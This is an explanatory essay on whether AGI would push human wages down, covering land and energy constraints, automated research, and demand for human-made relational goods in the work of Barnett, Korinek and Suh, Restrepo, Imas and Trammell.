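The cost of answering a test question is also a poor guide to the cost of replacing a worker. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also point out that annual gains in microprocessor performance slowed from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. The kinds of chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but face the same physical limits.

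### Land, energy and the subsistence wage

Food and housing need land and energy, which AI may not make cheaper and might even bid away from people. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, adds land to the production function:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c

Here A is productivity, L is human and AI labour combined, K is capital, W is a fixed amount of land, and the exponents add up to 1. If labour and capital both double, the wage is multiplied by 2^(−c), because each worker has less land to work with.

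The size of this effect depends on c. If c is 0.1, doubling labour and capital lowers the wage by only 7 per cent. Increasing both a thousandfold halves the wage, and doubling productivity would offset that fall.

Wages could fall much sooner if AI workers multiply faster than factories and railways. If a is 0.6, increasing labour tenfold without adding capital would cut the wage by 60 per cent. Barnett expects AI to speed up construction and innovation as well, and thinks this could hold wages up for many years.

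Barnett is pessimistic about wages in the long run because technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding more AI and capital to the same amount of land would push wages down again.

Comparative advantage implies that people gain from trade, but their wages could still be too low to buy enough food. In the classical theory of population, wages below subsistence would shrink the workforce, which would eventually raise wages again. AGI could replace the missing workers, so wages could fall to the cost of running an AI, which might be less than the cost of feeding a person.

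Korinek and Suh reach a similar result when they add a fixed factor, such as minerals, that receives 10 per cent of income. Wages then peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, where they would otherwise grow for ever, and labour loses its premium over capital after about 25 years.

The difference arises because minerals limit how much capital is worth accumulating. Investment continues only until the yearly return on a machine falls to 0.14, just enough to cover depreciation and households' impatience. A worker who does the same work as a machine then earns 0.14 too, compared with 0.50 under full automation without the fixed factor.

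Horses are the usual historical warning. Smith acknowledges that they had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but motor vehicles still replaced them. Horses needed urban land for stables and human time for their care, and both had become more valuable in other uses. People and AI could similarly compete for energy, and AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until others could not afford food.

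Smith replies that governments would probably limit AI's use of energy before they let people starve. Smith also argues that energy may not be what limits compute, since the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. Factories that can make only chips do not take resources from farms as directly as a data centre that uses a lot of power would. People, unlike horses, can also own land and machines, but this protects their income, not their wages.

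Barnett puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. These figures are personal judgements, because the production function doesn't give dates or probabilities, and they also allow for regulation and for customers who prefer to hire people. Benzell gives a 70 per cent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and Fradkin suggests about 80 per cent. These odds are hard to compare with Barnett's, which concern a different outcome and run from 2025 rather than from the arrival of AGI.

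### How automated research could raise wages again

Under full automation in Korinek and Suh's main model, the wage equals productivity, A, so better technology raises it. They extend the model to let machines do research. More capital then produces more ideas, which raise productivity, and the extra output can be invested in more capital. Once automation has gone far enough, output and wages become infinite in finite time, even though the labour share is falling.

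Restrepo's version has no such explosion, because compute grows at a given rate regardless of output. If that rate is g, technology grows at g/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The formula for output implies that wages also grow at g/β, while output grows at g(1 + 1/β). If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and β is 2, wages grow by 10 per cent a year and output by 30 per cent, so workers' share of income approaches zero even though their wages keep rising.

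Smith's claim about opportunity cost can hold in this case. Research keeps making compute more productive, so the value of a unit of compute rises without limit, and the cost of using compute to replace a worker rises with it.

Neither of these research models includes a fixed factor. Korinek and Suh expect scarce inputs to eventually limit both production and research, but they do not model the two forces together. With Barnett's production function and a c of 0.1, productivity would need to grow at least a tenth as fast as labour and capital to keep the wage from falling. This would be easy while innovation is rapid, but impossible if technology reaches its limits while AI keeps multiplying.

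### When the wage would be zero

A wage below subsistence can still be well above zero. In Restrepo's equation, the wage is always positive because every worker saves some compute and compute always has another use. It could reach zero if either condition failed.

Fradkin doubts that people would save anything in a fully automated chip factory. They would need space and supervision, and their mistakes could spoil the work around them. If a person's work saves $100 of compute but costs $100 in checking, delays and errors, no employer would pay for it. The equation leaves out these costs. The wage also tends to zero in Edhan and Hellman's model, where displaced workers cannot do a machine's job.

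People might also lose access to the tools that make their work useful. Benzell points out that investors may stop building equipment for people if equipment for AI earns more. If AI can earn $50 an hour with a tool and a person can produce only $30 with it, renting the tool leaves nothing for a wage, so the person would have to work without it.

Replacing a worker would also cost nothing if compute became so plentiful that an extra unit had no use. Restrepo rules this out by assuming constant returns, under which more of every kind of work always produces more output. It could happen if people had all they wanted of everything compute can provide, but those goods would then be nearly free too.

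People with land and tools could still produce for themselves and one another even if no employer would pay for their labour. Those with neither would depend on other income, such as dividends, public support or charity.

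## Whether demand for human-made goods would keep wages up

The cap on wages in the previous section assumes that buyers don't care who made a product, but for some goods they do. An audience that has paid to hear a human pianist doesn't get what it wanted from a robot, even one that plays every note perfectly. So even if machines could do every task, some labour might still have no substitute.

In this case, the extra amount that buyers will pay for human work limits the wage. Suppose a machine can give a music lesson for $5 and a pupil would pay up to $30 more for a human teacher. The teacher can charge up to $35, and could still charge up to $30 if the machine lesson became free. Cheaper compute cannot remove that premium, but the number of pupils willing to pay it limits how many teachers it can support.

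### How much spending must reach workers

The average wage is still the labour share times output per worker, and the labour share now depends on s, the share of spending that ends up as pay for human work. If s falls from 60 per cent to 10 per cent while output per worker rises tenfold, the average wage rises by two thirds. If s falls to 1 per cent with the same rise in output, the wage falls by five sixths. The wage stays the same if s falls to 6 per cent with ten times the output, or to 0.6 per cent with a hundred times the output.

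If most of that 10 per cent went to a few famous performers, the typical worker could be worse off than before even if the average wage rose. A higher average wage would buy far more machine-made goods but hardly any more human services, because an hour of average pay buys about an hour of someone else's work however rich the economy becomes.

### Why richer people might buy more human work

The economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that s would stay substantial because of the relational sector, meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. Imas includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as art and crafts. When AI makes ordinary commodities cheaper, people can buy more with their incomes, and richer people spend a larger fraction of their income on relational goods. Relational goods also become more expensive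 relative to everything else, because automating them would destroy part of their appeal. If buyers do not cut back much in response, the share of spending that goes to these goods rises further.

The precedent is farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 per cent now. As food became cheap, people spent the savings on other things because they could eat only so much. Imas concedes that labour's share of income may shrink, and claims only that it would not shrink to zero. A companion technical note sets out the argument formally.

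### What studies of spending can show

The historical evidence comes mainly from *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020), a study of why employment moves from farms to factories and then to services as countries develop. People may buy more services because they are richer (an income effect) or because relative prices have changed (a price effect). To separate the two, Comin and colleagues fitted a model of demand to post-war data for 39 countries. Price effects alone accounted for 27 per cent of the predicted shift between manufacturing and services within countries, and Comin and colleagues attributed the other 73 per cent to income effects. Imas quotes a figure of over 75 per cent for income effects, which comes from the paper's 2019 version.

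Income clearly affects demand for services, but "services" include banking and software, much of which buyers would happily take from a machine. The effect also weakens as countries get richer. According to the estimates for 2000, a 10 per cent rise in total spending at constant prices would raise spending on services by about 12.9 per cent in Tanzania but only 10.4 per cent in the Netherlands. Once services make up most of a budget, they cannot grow much faster than the budget. At the Dutch rate, a tenfold rise in spending would raise services' share by only about a tenth of its initial level.

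Imas also points out that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and that the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Hubmer (2018) combined household spending surveys for 1980–2015 with accounts of about 400 American industries, counting the labour at every stage of supply. He found that richer households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. Economic growth by itself therefore raises the labour share.

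In Hubmer's model, this income effect offset the replacement of labour by machines until the early 1980s. Equipment prices then began to fall faster, which outweighed the taste for labour-intensive goods and reduced the labour share. Labour-intensive goods are also not necessarily relational. For example, drafting a contract has taken a lot of labour because machines could not do it, but AGI could.

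Imas argues that the rich would not tire of relational goods because people wish to own what others want but cannot have. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested this wish with real purchases. In one experiment, 118 people attended sessions offering a custom T-shirt. When the experimenter barred a few of them at random from bidding, the rest would pay a median of $5, compared with $2.50 when everyone could bid. The overall increase was smaller, at nearly 50 per cent. In another experiment, 100 people said what they would pay for an art print, and the median rose from $4 to $6 if only 60 of them would get the chance to buy it. A third experiment found no such effect when people knew that the others wanted the print no more than they did.

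Exclusion raised the price of the T-shirt regardless of who had made it, and a machine could produce a limited edition as easily as a person could. Imas describes newer work with Graelin Mandel that tests whether the effect depends on human work. People bid for art prints whose descriptions differed in how much AI had contributed. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print and 21 per cent to that of an AI-made one. In a 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, however, Imas said that the number of copies made no difference for AI art.

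On either account, human work gains more from being rare. But a premium on one print doesn't show what share of their income people would spend on such things if they were a hundred times richer. People may also overstate their preference for human work. *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (Porter, 2025) describes research by Martin Abel and Reed Johnson, who found that many consumers say they value human labour but seem unwilling to pay for it.

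### Whether people would ever have enough from machines

Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, accepts that even a mild preference for human work could keep the labour share high, but doubts that it will. His Forethought essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives an example of how it could. Each person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human work. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people at most one. The price of each is proportional to the satisfaction from one more unit of it. The first three rows of the table apply this formula with L fixed at 1, and the last row extends it to ten kinds of machine-made goods, each as satisfying as the first.

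| Machine-made goods per person | Kinds of machine-made goods | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 1 | 52% |
| 10 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 10 | 1% |

When machines keep producing more of the same goods, people soon have enough of them. Another unit is then worth almost nothing, and nearly all spending goes to human work. But if machines keep producing new kinds of goods, people never have enough, and the share of spending that goes to human work shrinks.

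Trammell expects the future to look more like the last row. In the interview with Patel, Trammell imagines someone in Mongolia centuries ago who predicts that people will soon have all the horses, yurts and yogurt they want and will spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and the share spent on singers stayed negligible. In the United States today, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent of GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 per cent.

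Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison. Doctors spend much of their time on insurance forms and phone calls. If machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient, and patients would pay more for a person to do those two things, medicine would belong to the relational sector. Imas counts nearly 50 million people now working in fields such as education, care and hospitality in the United States. That is roughly an upper bound, because much of the work in those fields has no human premium. Imas acknowledges that nobody has measured how much extra people would pay for a human in each job, and the disagreement with Trammell depends heavily on those amounts.

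Human services also take up the buyer's time. A mediocre film takes up a viewer's evening, and if machines offered something far better for the same evening, the viewer might turn down the film even if it were free. Trammell compares this to ride-hailing, where many passengers already prefer a driverless car. The argument applies to wages as well as to the labour share, because workers can't earn a living from a service that people wouldn't accept for free.

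### Replacing or imitating the human touch

Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch. An AI therapist might be as good as the best in the world, know the patient perfectly, never get tired and be available at any hour. Restrepo doubts that people would still insist on a human therapist, or would deny a sick child a better diagnosis because it lacked empathy. On this view, a preference for people increases the compute needed to replace them, so it raises the cap on wages without removing it.

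This argument is persuasive for medicine, since patients mainly want to get well. It is much less persuasive for a chess championship, where spectators come to see which person wins and would gain nothing from a machine's stronger play.

Buyers will pay extra for human-made goods only if they believe a person made them. Columbia Business School describes experiments with 28 images, half of them lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half AI-generated in similar styles. In a preliminary test, participants generally could not tell the two apart, even when they felt strongly that they could. Any difference in how participants valued the images therefore had to come from the labels saying whether a person or AI made them, and false labels would have had the same effect.

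Fakes would reduce the pay of honest sellers. If a listener would pay $30 extra for a human-made recording, but half the recordings sold as human-made were fakes, the label would be worth only about $15. Live performance and personal care are easier to verify, at least until robots can pass for people. Imas expects new occupations to include "provenance certifiers".

### Who would pay, and how many would compete

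Workers who lost jobs elsewhere would look for work in the relational sector. If every American worker moved into the fields that now employ 50 million, those fields would have roughly three times as many workers, and spending on what they produce would have to triple to keep average pay there steady. In the earlier example, as the number of music teachers grew, they would have to attract pupils who care less about having a human teacher, so the $30 premium would shrink.

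The extra spending would have to come largely from the people who own the machines. If workers spend a fraction h of their income on one another's services and owners spend a fraction c of theirs on workers' services, labour's share of all income is c/(1 − h + c). If workers spend half their income this way, their share is about 9 per cent when owners spend 5 per cent of theirs on workers' services, and about 29 per cent when owners spend 20 per cent. If owners bought nothing from workers, workers could not pay for machine-made goods and could only trade among themselves.

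Patel observes that very rich people hire personal instructors and performers but keep most of their wealth invested in companies. Trammell adds that people who never have enough of what capital provides will also save the most, so they will eventually own most of the wealth and their tastes will determine most spending. Imas replies that tycoons have usually wanted other people's admiration and ended up spending their fortunes, for example on libraries. Imas also expects returns on investment to fall once most people have enough machine-made goods, which would encourage the rich to consume more. But Imas has no answer if wealth is so concentrated that a few exceptional savers are enough to bring about the outcome Trammell describes, and accepts that the argument changes if people can live forever.

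### Jobs kept human by choice or law

A society might also decide that certain roles, perhaps those of judges and priests, should stay human. The economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs call such work "nostalgic jobs". Licensing rules already protect lawyers, partly because clients and regulators want someone to hold responsible. Trammell thinks such protections are temporary, because a political system run by AI might become much more efficient than the alternatives and outcompete them.

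The effect of these rules on wages depends on whether the protected work limits production. Reserving the priesthood for people would not limit a factory's output, but requiring a person to approve every shipment would. Suppose the law permanently reserved 1 per cent of tasks for people in the earlier example of Korinek and Suh's model, which has one unit of labour. Output could then never exceed 10,000, however much capital the economy accumulated. As output approached that limit, nearly all of it would go to workers.

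Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation can keep wages growing, but eventually means giving up almost all potential output. At their business-as-usual pace, machines take on 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. After 50 years, the economy would produce less than a thousandth as much as one that had automated fully. Wages would have more than doubled in the slower economy and collapsed in the faster one.

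A milder slowdown would reduce output far less. If machines took over 10 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, the same formulas give long-run wage growth of 16 per cent a year and output growth of the full 18 per cent, although the labour share would still approach zero. Trying to maximise the wage at every moment would stop wages from rising, because it would hold the return on capital at 12.5 per cent a year, below the 14 per cent that makes investment worthwhile, and the capital stock would stop growing.

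Redistribution could leave workers better off than even a successful slowdown. After 50 years, a 1 per cent tax on the faster economy's output would raise more than ten times everything the slower economy produced. But Imas worries that people who depend on a government payment for their basic needs would be at the mercy of whoever held power, and considers shares in capital safer because people would own them outright.
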